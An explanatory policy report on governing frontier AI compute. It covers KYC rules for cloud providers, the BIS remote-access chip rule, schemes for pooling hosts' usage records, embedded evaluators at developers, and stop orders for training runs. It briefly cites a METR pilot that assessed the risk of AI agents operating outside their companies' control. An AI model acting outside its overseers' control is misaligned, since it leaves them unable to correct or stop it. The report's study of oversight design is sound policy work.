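Under some newer proposals, regulators would still have to measure compute even if they stopped using it to decide which models a law covers. In December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would limit the share of compute that the five fastest-moving developers can use for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its own successors. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* reports that developers would file monthly safety reports, independent verifiers would check them, and the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter.

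A limit on the share of compute used for self-improvement is harder to check than a threshold, because the verifier needs to know both the amount used for self-improvement and the developer's total across all hosts. Suppose a developer has 1 million accelerators and uses 300,000 of them for self-improvement, a share of 30 percent. If it then rents another 500,000 to serve customers, the share falls to 20 percent, even though the developer does as much self-improvement as before.

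Looking at only one host could be badly misleading. If the developer did all of this research at a single host that supplied 300,000 accelerators, that host's share would be 100 percent and every other host's would be zero. The verifier could confirm the total from the hosts' billing records, but would need access to the developer's own job records to tell which work counted as self-improvement.

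## Identity checks and remote-access rules for compute providers

The reporting laws now in force do not cover compute providers, but officials and researchers have proposed that providers follow know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a company to verify who a customer is and who ultimately controls it. Governments would learn little about large US developers from these rules, because every company that hosts OpenAI or Anthropic already knows who is renting its machines. KYC is mainly useful against buyers who hide their identity or whom export law bars from using advanced chips.

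### The 2023 proposal

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require providers to check any customer whose total use reaches a set number of FLOP. They suggested starting at the level of the leading models of the day, which only a handful of models would have reached. GPT-4, one of those leading models, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, by outside estimates.

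The provider would record the customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. It would also record the birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the company or otherwise has substantial control over it. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and look into anyone subletting the machines. It would keep a record of customers it refused.

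The provider would report a customer that crossed the threshold only if the customer also matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. A customer might match the profile because it is on a US sanctions list, has strong ties to a country of concern, cannot explain its funding, or has asked for far more compute than developers typically use for leading models. Only the last of these signs is likely to apply to a large US developer.

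Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached 100 percent without passing the checks would lose access. Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP and each accelerator has the same speed and utilization as in the earlier examples. A customer with 10,000 accelerators would trigger the first warning after 29 days and the second after 46, and would reach the threshold after 58. With 100,000 accelerators, the cutoff would come only about a day after the second warning. The short notice probably wouldn't matter much, because customers rarely get that many chips without negotiating with a sales team, which can do the checks before anyone signs a contract.

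### What the US government did next

The US government had already started work on broader identity checks. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, to help fight cyberattacks. Commerce did not propose a rule until January 2024. It would have required US cloud companies to identify foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to make foreign resellers do the same. Companies would also have had 15 days to report a foreign customer that was training a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

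The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have finalized its proposal. The reporting duty came from the rescinded Executive Order 14110, but the identity checks came from Trump's 2021 order, so Commerce could probably still adopt the checks without the reports. Even the full proposal covered only foreign customers, so it would have revealed nothing about US developers.

KYC has since entered US law through export controls. A January 2026 rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies KYC requirements to certain chips that US companies want to sell to China and Macau. The recipient must screen remote users to keep out unauthorized ones. The license application must also list any remote users that are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of them.

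### The November 2026 rule

That left a gap for chips in other countries. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through a cloud was not subject to its export rules. A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia, for example.

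In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to companies with an ultimate parent in China, wherever those companies operate. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), this requirement dates from November 2023. But these companies could still rent the same chips from an unrelated owner.

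The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of this gap. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that will give restricted customers "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power." Restricted customers are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. BIS will review applications case by case. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid liability by not asking.

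The rule also covers data centers that already have their chips. If such a data center later starts providing significant compute to a restricted customer, its owner or operator needs a license. A data center that was already doing so has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or posts for an online store or social network.

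This BIS rule regulates the movement and use of chips, not cloud service itself. Its text covers data centers "wherever located," but US export law defines an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. A US data center that buys its chips domestically may therefore fall outside the rule, even if it rents them to a Chinese company.

The rule also requires a license for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that sellers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Those reports may be all the government learns about US developers from the rule, and they show where chips are going but not what anyone trains on them.

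### How much compute is "significant"

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing speed. A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The accelerator in the earlier examples performs 1,000 trillion operations per second. With 16-bit numbers, its TPP is

1,000 × 16 = 16,000

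This is close to the TPP of an Nvidia H100. The threshold therefore equals 750 such accelerators, which would cost about $13 million a year at the illustrative $2 per accelerator-hour. It is far below the thresholds in the AI safety laws, since 750 accelerators at 40 percent utilization would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Because TPP measures speed, a customer could apparently rent 750 accelerators indefinitely without exceeding the threshold, but would exceed it by renting 800 for a week.

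Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts the TPP at a single data center or across "linked data centers," which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Unlinked sites apparently count separately, even if they have the same owner.

It is less clear how to count several customers at one site. Morrison Foerster says the threshold applies to compute for restricted "companies," while Wiley says it applies to compute for "an entity." The first wording suggests adding up the compute of all restricted customers at a site, and the second suggests counting each customer's compute separately. The difference also matters for affiliates, since two subsidiaries of one Chinese parent are both restricted but are separate companies.

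Suppose a Chinese company rents 600 accelerators from each of three providers. The table compares this with some other arrangements.

| Arrangement | TPP at each site | Total TPP | License needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 accelerators at each of three unrelated providers, not linked | 9.6 million | 28.8 million | Apparently not |
| 600 at each of three unlinked sites of one provider | 9.6 million | 28.8 million | Apparently not |
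| 600 at each of three linked sites | 9.6 million | 28.8 million | Yes |
| 800 at one site | 12.8 million | 12.8 million | Yes |
| Two subsidiaries of one Chinese parent, with 400 each at one site | 12.8 million | 12.8 million | Depends on how BIS counts customers |

In the first case, the customer has 2.4 times the threshold, but no single provider exceeds it. If the customer connected the three clusters to train one model, BIS could argue that they had become linked. But each provider would need a license only if it knew about the others, and it might see only encrypted traffic to an outside address.

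The low threshold limits what a customer can gain by splitting its work. A customer would need 43 unlinked data centers to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days without exceeding 750 accelerators at any of them. It would need only five for 10^25 FLOP, which is much more realistic. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the way BIS adds up TPP as key issues to raise.

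### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would extend BIS's powers under the 2018 export control law to the use of controlled chips over a network. BIS could then regulate rentals directly, with a firmer legal basis than it has under the November rule, which regulates rentals only through controls on the chips.

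The Senate is divided over how the bill should define cloud services, and the definition could decide which companies have to check their customers. If it covered only rented machines, a Chinese company could still pay for answers from a model running on the same chips. If it covered any service delivered from someone else's computers, it could include ordinary email and accounting software. A test based on how much advanced computing a customer controls would avoid some of this problem, but the customer of a hosted model doesn't control any particular chip.

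### Who is behind the customer

A provider can check only the company that signs the contract, and that company may not be the one using the chips.

In the simplest case, a provider in Singapore might rent 2,000 accelerators to a local reseller, which divides them among customers the provider doesn't know. The November rule covers "indirect" access, so the provider can't ignore those customers, but it relies on the reseller for information about them. If there are three companies in the chain and each has a 90 percent chance of passing on accurate information about the user (an illustrative figure), the provider will get accurate information only about 73 percent of the time.

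Subleases create the same problem after the first check. A developer that has committed to years of minimum payments may want to sublet machines it no longer needs, and would then become a compute provider itself, as SpaceX has. Egan and Heim propose that providers ask about subletting at the start and watch for later changes in use. A contract could also require the provider's consent to any sublease.

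Neoclouds often rent capacity to hyperscalers. Microsoft, for example, has rented from Nebius and Lambda, and its own customers may use those machines. The neocloud's records would then correctly name Microsoft as the customer but not identify the user. This is less worrying than renting to an unknown reseller, because Microsoft has the staff and records to do the checks. But a government that asked only the owner of the chips might not learn who was using them.

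Foreign subsidiaries are harder to identify because their local documents may not mention the parent. A guide on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, advises exporters to find out where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, not just where the customer is located. Ownership tests also differ. If a Chinese investor owns 30 percent of a Singaporean company and has no other control over it, Egan and Heim's scheme would record that investor as a beneficial owner, but the company might still have no Chinese parent under the November rule. BIS still expects providers to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in restricted countries, so a provider should at least ask about the investor.

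A determined buyer could hide behind shell companies. Suppose four companies each own 24 percent of a customer, and one person secretly controls all four. That person controls 96 percent of the customer, but a provider that checked only direct shareholders would find nobody above 25 percent. In 2023, Egan and Heim hoped a new federal requirement for companies to disclose their owners would help, but the Treasury Department exempted US companies from it in March 2025. They also suggested government spot checks, which are practical when few customers need large amounts of compute.

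KYC could be most valuable in such cases. In the earlier example, where an unfamiliar company splits a large run among four hosts, any host could notice that the company had no clear source of money, or that its directors worked for someone else, without knowing what it was training.

### Objections from industry and privacy advocates

An obvious objection to identity checks is their cost, since US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme would affect only a few customers of a few well-resourced providers, and that those customers already give their banks most of the same information. This is a good answer for a threshold at the level of GPT-4, which they say cost an estimated $50 million to train, but a weaker one for the November rule, under which a small data center may have to investigate anyone renting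 several hundred accelerators.

Customers may also fear that KYC will let providers look at their work. Egan and Heim's scheme wouldn't require this, because billing records are enough to estimate total use, though not to confirm what the compute was for. KYC can still harm privacy, because providers have to store owners' home addresses and identity numbers. The theft of Uber drivers' license data through Fireworks AI shows that such records can leak from an AI company. Providers could reduce this risk by keeping proof of the check and deleting the documents, though investigators would then have less information.

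Another worry is that strict rules will drive customers away from US technology. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers for this reason, arguing that it would reduce US companies' market share and push China toward its own chips. They preferred limits on large users, because a provider can switch off rented chips at any time, but nobody can take back exported chips. The November rule is closer to their approach than to a ban, since it has a threshold and allows licenses, but its limit of 750 accelerators is much lower than they had in mind. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

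Lawyers and policy experts have questioned how the government made the rule. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable," which matters to companies that relied on BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. The officials who have to interpret "linked" and "significant" may therefore not be the ones who chose those words.

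Providers may not comply. Egan and Heim point out that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. BIS will have trouble inspecting data centers in other countries, but it can refuse their operators new chips. For a neocloud that depends on buying each new generation of Nvidia chips, losing access could be a much bigger threat than a fine.

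## How records from several providers could be combined and acted on

A provider can use identity checks to learn who its customer is, but not how much compute that customer rents elsewhere. To find out how much compute went into one model, somebody has to add up the providers' records or check the developer's own. The table compares four ways of doing this.

| Design | What goes in | Who sees it | What it catches | How it fails |
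|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts share with one another | Large customers' identities and total use | Other hosts, including the customer's rivals | A buyer that spreads one order over several hosts | Some hosts stay out, or misuse what they learn |
| Hosts report to one authority | Each customer's chips, hours and estimated FLOP | The authority | A customer whose combined use passes a threshold | The total mixes many jobs, and some foreign hosts don't report |
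| The authority checks a developer's ledger against hosts' receipts | Every large job, with its host, hours and purpose | The authority | Missing hours and false totals | False labels, and hosts that nobody declares |
| Evaluators work inside the developer | Job records, internal data and staff interviews | The evaluators, and the public in part | Which model the compute went into | The developer limits access or redacts the findings |

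### Sharing between hosts

Compute providers already exchange some customer data with other companies to detect fraud and judge credit risk, according to Heim and colleagues. In a scheme for AI, each provider would list its large customers and how much compute each had used. The providers would compare lists, add up the compute used by any customer they shared, and alert the government if the total passed a threshold. Egan and Heim suggest this kind of sharing to catch buyers who split their orders among providers.

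US banks do something similar under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. A bank that suspects money laundering or terrorist financing can ask another bank what it knows about a customer. Participation is voluntary, but both banks must first register with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office. The law then protects them from lawsuits over what they share.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a payment between two banks leaves a matching record at each, while the only link between two hosts' shares of a training run may be encrypted traffic. Banks also seldom compete with their customers, whereas Google, Microsoft and SpaceX compete with Anthropic. If Anthropic's hosts pooled their figures, each of these companies would learn Anthropic's total compute, not just the share it supplied.

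The hosts would also learn how a shared customer divides its spending among them, which could help them keep prices high. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges of information. They find some hope in a statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cybersecurity threats would be unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They recommend similar guidance for compute, or protection by statute. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for AI developers to stop work together when a model shows dangerous capabilities, faces the same legal problem. One version replaces the developers' agreement with a legal duty to pause. A legal duty to share records would probably help hosts too, because companies that obey a statute have a better defense than rivals that made a private deal.

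Hosts could use cryptography to add up their figures without revealing them. Suppose hosts A, B, C and D each recorded 78 units for a customer, where one unit is 10^24 FLOP. A adds a secret random number, say 640, to its 78 and passes 718 to B. B adds its 78 and passes 796 to C, C passes 874 to D, and D returns 952 to A. A subtracts 640 and announces the total of 312 units, or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If a running total goes above 999, the hosts drop the thousands digit, so a host can't learn anything about the earlier figures from the number it receives.

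In this simple version, B and D could work out C's figure by sharing what they know. Better versions prevent this by splitting every figure into random pieces. But no version detects whether a host entered a false number, and the method can't keep figures private with only two hosts, because each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's.

Egan and Heim also mention private set intersection, a technique that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. It could help identify a buyer that uses a different shell company at each host, but only if the hosts compare the owners' identity numbers, since the company names wouldn't match. Hosts don't need the technique for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose main suppliers are public knowledge.

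### Reporting to one authority

Hosts could instead report to a government office, so that no competitor sees the figures. Each host would send the customer's name and ultimate parent company, the type and number of chips, and the hours of use. The office would group customers by parent company, add up their compute and question any company above the threshold. If one developer used 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP at each of four hosts, the office would see a total of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

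The office still wouldn't know how much compute was used to train any one model. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use could be two to four times the compute of the training run, because the developer also runs experiments. A developer that used 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total could therefore have trained a model with anywhere from 0.8 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The office would have good reason to ask the developer whether the model had crossed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but couldn't tell from the hosts' reports alone.

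Section 314(a) of the same banking law could be a model for a less intrusive version. Investigators give FinCEN the names of suspects, FinCEN sends them to thousands of financial institutions, and each has two weeks to search its records and report any matches. A compute authority could likewise send hosts a short list of developers and ask only about those. It would collect nothing on ordinary customers, but would miss any developer it had never heard of.

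Developers would probably object that the reports reveal trade secrets. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization, and lets agencies withhold confidential business information from public records requests. Hacking is harder to prevent, and a database of where each developer trains, and on how many chips, would help a thief choose which host to attack. The office could reduce this risk by keeping only the totals after checking them.

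The reach of a US reporting law would also depend on who owns the data centers. The law could cover Amazon's data centers abroad, although local privacy rules might conflict with it. It would be much harder to apply to a British company such as Nscale outside the United States. Heim and colleagues warn that unless many countries adopt such rules, AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight.

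Banking regulators deal with this problem through the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989. Members write its 40 recommendations into their own laws, and it publishes lists of countries that fail to apply adequate safeguards. Members then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. The financial intelligence offices of 166 countries and territories also share information through a separate body, the Egmont Group. Egan and Heim want a similar organization for compute.

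A blacklist hurts a bank because the bank needs to send money through banks in other countries. A data center doesn't need other data centers in the same way, but it does need chips. Egan and Heim suggest that the United States could ultimately enforce a common scheme by threatening to withhold chips. That threat would be weaker against a host that could buy Chinese chips instead.

### A ledger checked against receipts

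In the third design, the developer enters every large job in a compute ledger, and each host sends the authority a receipt for the chips and hours it supplied. The design uses both records because the developer knows what each job was for and the hosts can confirm how many chips it used. Anthropic has already published figures on how it allocates its compute, but a ledger would also link each job to a host.

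Suppose a developer declares a training run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, divided equally among four hosts. It rents 40,000 accelerators from each host for 90 days, or 86.4 million accelerator-hours per host. For each host, the ledger lists 54.0 million hours as training, 28.1 million as inference, and 4.3 million as idle or under repair. The chips have the same speed and utilization as in the earlier examples, and all the figures are illustrative.

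| Case | Hours in the ledger | Hours on the receipts | Declared run (FLOP) | Actual run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matches | 345.6 million | 345.6 million | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Undeclared fifth host | 345.6 million | 399.6 million, if the fifth host reports | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^26 |
| Training labeled as inference at one host | 345.6 million | 345.6 million | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 |

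When everything matches, the authority knows that the developer has accounted for every hour it rented from these hosts. It does not yet know whether the labels are right or whether there are other hosts. It also has to trust the developer's utilization figure, because the hours would match even if that figure were wrong.

In the second case, the developer also used 25,000 accelerators at a fifth host. If the authority asks only the hosts in the ledger for receipts, it will find nothing wrong. So every large host should have to send receipts for all its large customers, whether or not those customers have declared that they use it. The fifth host's receipt for 54.0 million accelerator-hours would then have no matching entry in the ledger. An auditor could also find the host through the developer's accounts, since those hours would cost $108 million at $2 each.

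Mislabeling is harder to catch. In the third case, 28.1 million hours labeled as inference at one host were part of the training run, and counting them adds 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP to the run's total. The host's classifier might flag them as training. The authority could also ask for evidence of the inference, such as the number of requests the developer answered there, and compare it with the other three hosts. A mismatch might have an innocent explanation, because reinforcement learning mixes training and inference. The extra compute wouldn't change the developer's duties under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for a run this large, but it would for a developer that had declared 8 × 10^25.

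### Finding hosts that nobody declares

If the fifth host sends no receipt, the authority needs another way to discover it. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and nobody knew how many held AI chips. The authority could use a chip registry to list the ones that do. Manufacturers would record the serial number and first buyer of every advanced chip, and owners would report each later sale or move. The authority could then ask the owner of any large group of chips who was renting them.

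Public estimates of AI compute are too rough to reveal the fifth host's 25,000 accelerators. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes data on how much compute five leading developers use, which adds to Epoch's earlier data on chip sales and owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Since OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million H100 equivalents, the world total would be roughly 11 to 17 million. The fifth host's accelerators would be about 0.2 percent of that total, far less than the uncertainty in the estimates.

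A registry is only useful if the chips are where their owners say they are. A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a challenge, which the chip signs and returns. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 500 kilometers of the server. The owner can delay the answer but can't speed it up. This can show that a chip is probably still in the right country, but not which building it is in or who is using it. Someone who extracted the chip's signing key, as researchers did with server processors in 2025, could answer from another machine.

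Location checks therefore help most against smuggling. To find an undeclared host, the authority would also have to visit some data centers, count the chips and ask to see the rental contracts. Millions of older chips that were never registered would remain a gap in oversight for years.

### Evaluators inside the developer

An evaluator who works inside a developer can use the developer's own records instead of reconstructing its activity from the outside. For example, Anthropic's software for assigning jobs to different providers presumably keeps records covering all of them. An evaluator who could read those records would see a run split across providers as one job and could spot training labeled as inference.

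METR has come closest to this so far. Between August and October 2026, it spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. The cloud providers' records could not have supported that conclusion, because they don't show how good the models are.

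METR also saw the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it said a speedup of more than two was plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

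Anthropic still controlled much of what METR could see and publish. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted information. In mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, and again kept the right to require some redactions (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)).

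This kind of oversight also works for developers that own their data centers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that assessed the risk that AI agents inside the participating companies would operate outside the companies' control. Google and Meta took part, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither METR project audited compute, but the same kind of access could support such an audit.

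Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require such access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he lists embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation and says some have begun work at Anthropic. The evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" at every frontier company, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Government agencies or organizations they license would also have to test frontier models. As Stanton describes them, none of the five principles relies on compute providers to monitor developers.

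Some of Amodei's rules would be almost impossible for a host to check. For example, he suggests a waiting period during which a much more capable new model may not help improve future models. Anthropic already waits 14 days. To a host, a model that writes research code looks much like one that answers customers, so only someone inside the developer could tell whether the developer was following the rule.

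The main weakness of a voluntary arrangement is the evaluators' lack of independence, since the developer picks them and can end their access. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race he wants to slow. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and model access. A legal right of access would help more, because evaluators could then publish unwelcome findings without risking that access.

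Evaluators can still miss a job if the developer keeps it off the systems they can see. Receipts from hosts would help, because the developer doesn't write them. Using both would work much better than using either alone, because evaluators are good at catching false labels and receipts are a good way to find missing hosts.

### Stopping work at every host

Egan and Heim want regulators to be able to order a provider to pause or end its service to a customer that breaks the rules. Such an order would stop a run hosted by one provider, but a run split evenly across four, and designed to survive the loss of one, would continue with three-quarters of its compute. Even if the run crashed, the developer could restart it elsewhere from a checkpoint. A stop order must therefore reach every host running the job, and any other host with the weights and enough spare chips to restart it.

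The more hosts an order must reach, the less likely they are all to carry it out on time. If each host has a 95 percent chance of doing so (an illustrative figure), the chance that all of them will is 81 percent with four hosts and 54 percent with twelve. Foreign hosts might also wait for an order from their own government.

The hosts may not be able to stop just the training run. On a bare-metal cluster, a host can cut the power or the network, but it doesn't control the developer's software and may not know which machines are serving the public. In the ledger example, cutting off the customer at all four hosts would also end its inference there. The order should therefore go first to the developer, which can stop one job everywhere at once. The developer could also have its key service withhold that model's key everywhere. Receipts and power readings from the hosts could then help confirm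 that the run had stopped. The hosts would cut off the machines only if the developer refused or had lost control of its own systems.

According to Stanton, Amodei's proposal would let the government block both commercial releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk, through a well-defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a model's deployment, while under the framework Anthropic published eight days later, in June 2026, the government could block or reverse one.

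The US government may not have this power today. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, no US statute explicitly mentions compute allocation or frontier training runs. A president would probably have to use the Defense Production Act or the law on economic emergencies, and nobody has used either to slow a technology. The Supreme Court has also read the emergency law narrowly, ruling 6–3 that it does not authorize tariffs in peacetime.

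Having many hosts also protects a developer if one host decides on its own to cut it off. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol. Parler had no other host ready and was offline for about a month. A frontier developer with a single host would be in the same position, and that host might be a competitor with a commercial reason to find a safety violation. With ten hosts, the developer would lose some capacity but could keep operating while it disputed the claim. However, a host with a good reason to refuse a customer would also have less effect, because the customer could move its work elsewhere.

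Sharing between hosts could remove this protection. If one host told the others that it suspected a violation, they might all drop the developer to avoid trouble, even if the suspicion was wrong. Hosts could instead send their suspicions to the authority, which would hear from the developer before ordering a general cutoff. A host could still act alone in an emergency, such as a model attacking other companies from its machines, but only for a few days unless the authority agreed. The developer would be safer from a rival's judgment, but not from a government that misused its power to order cutoffs.
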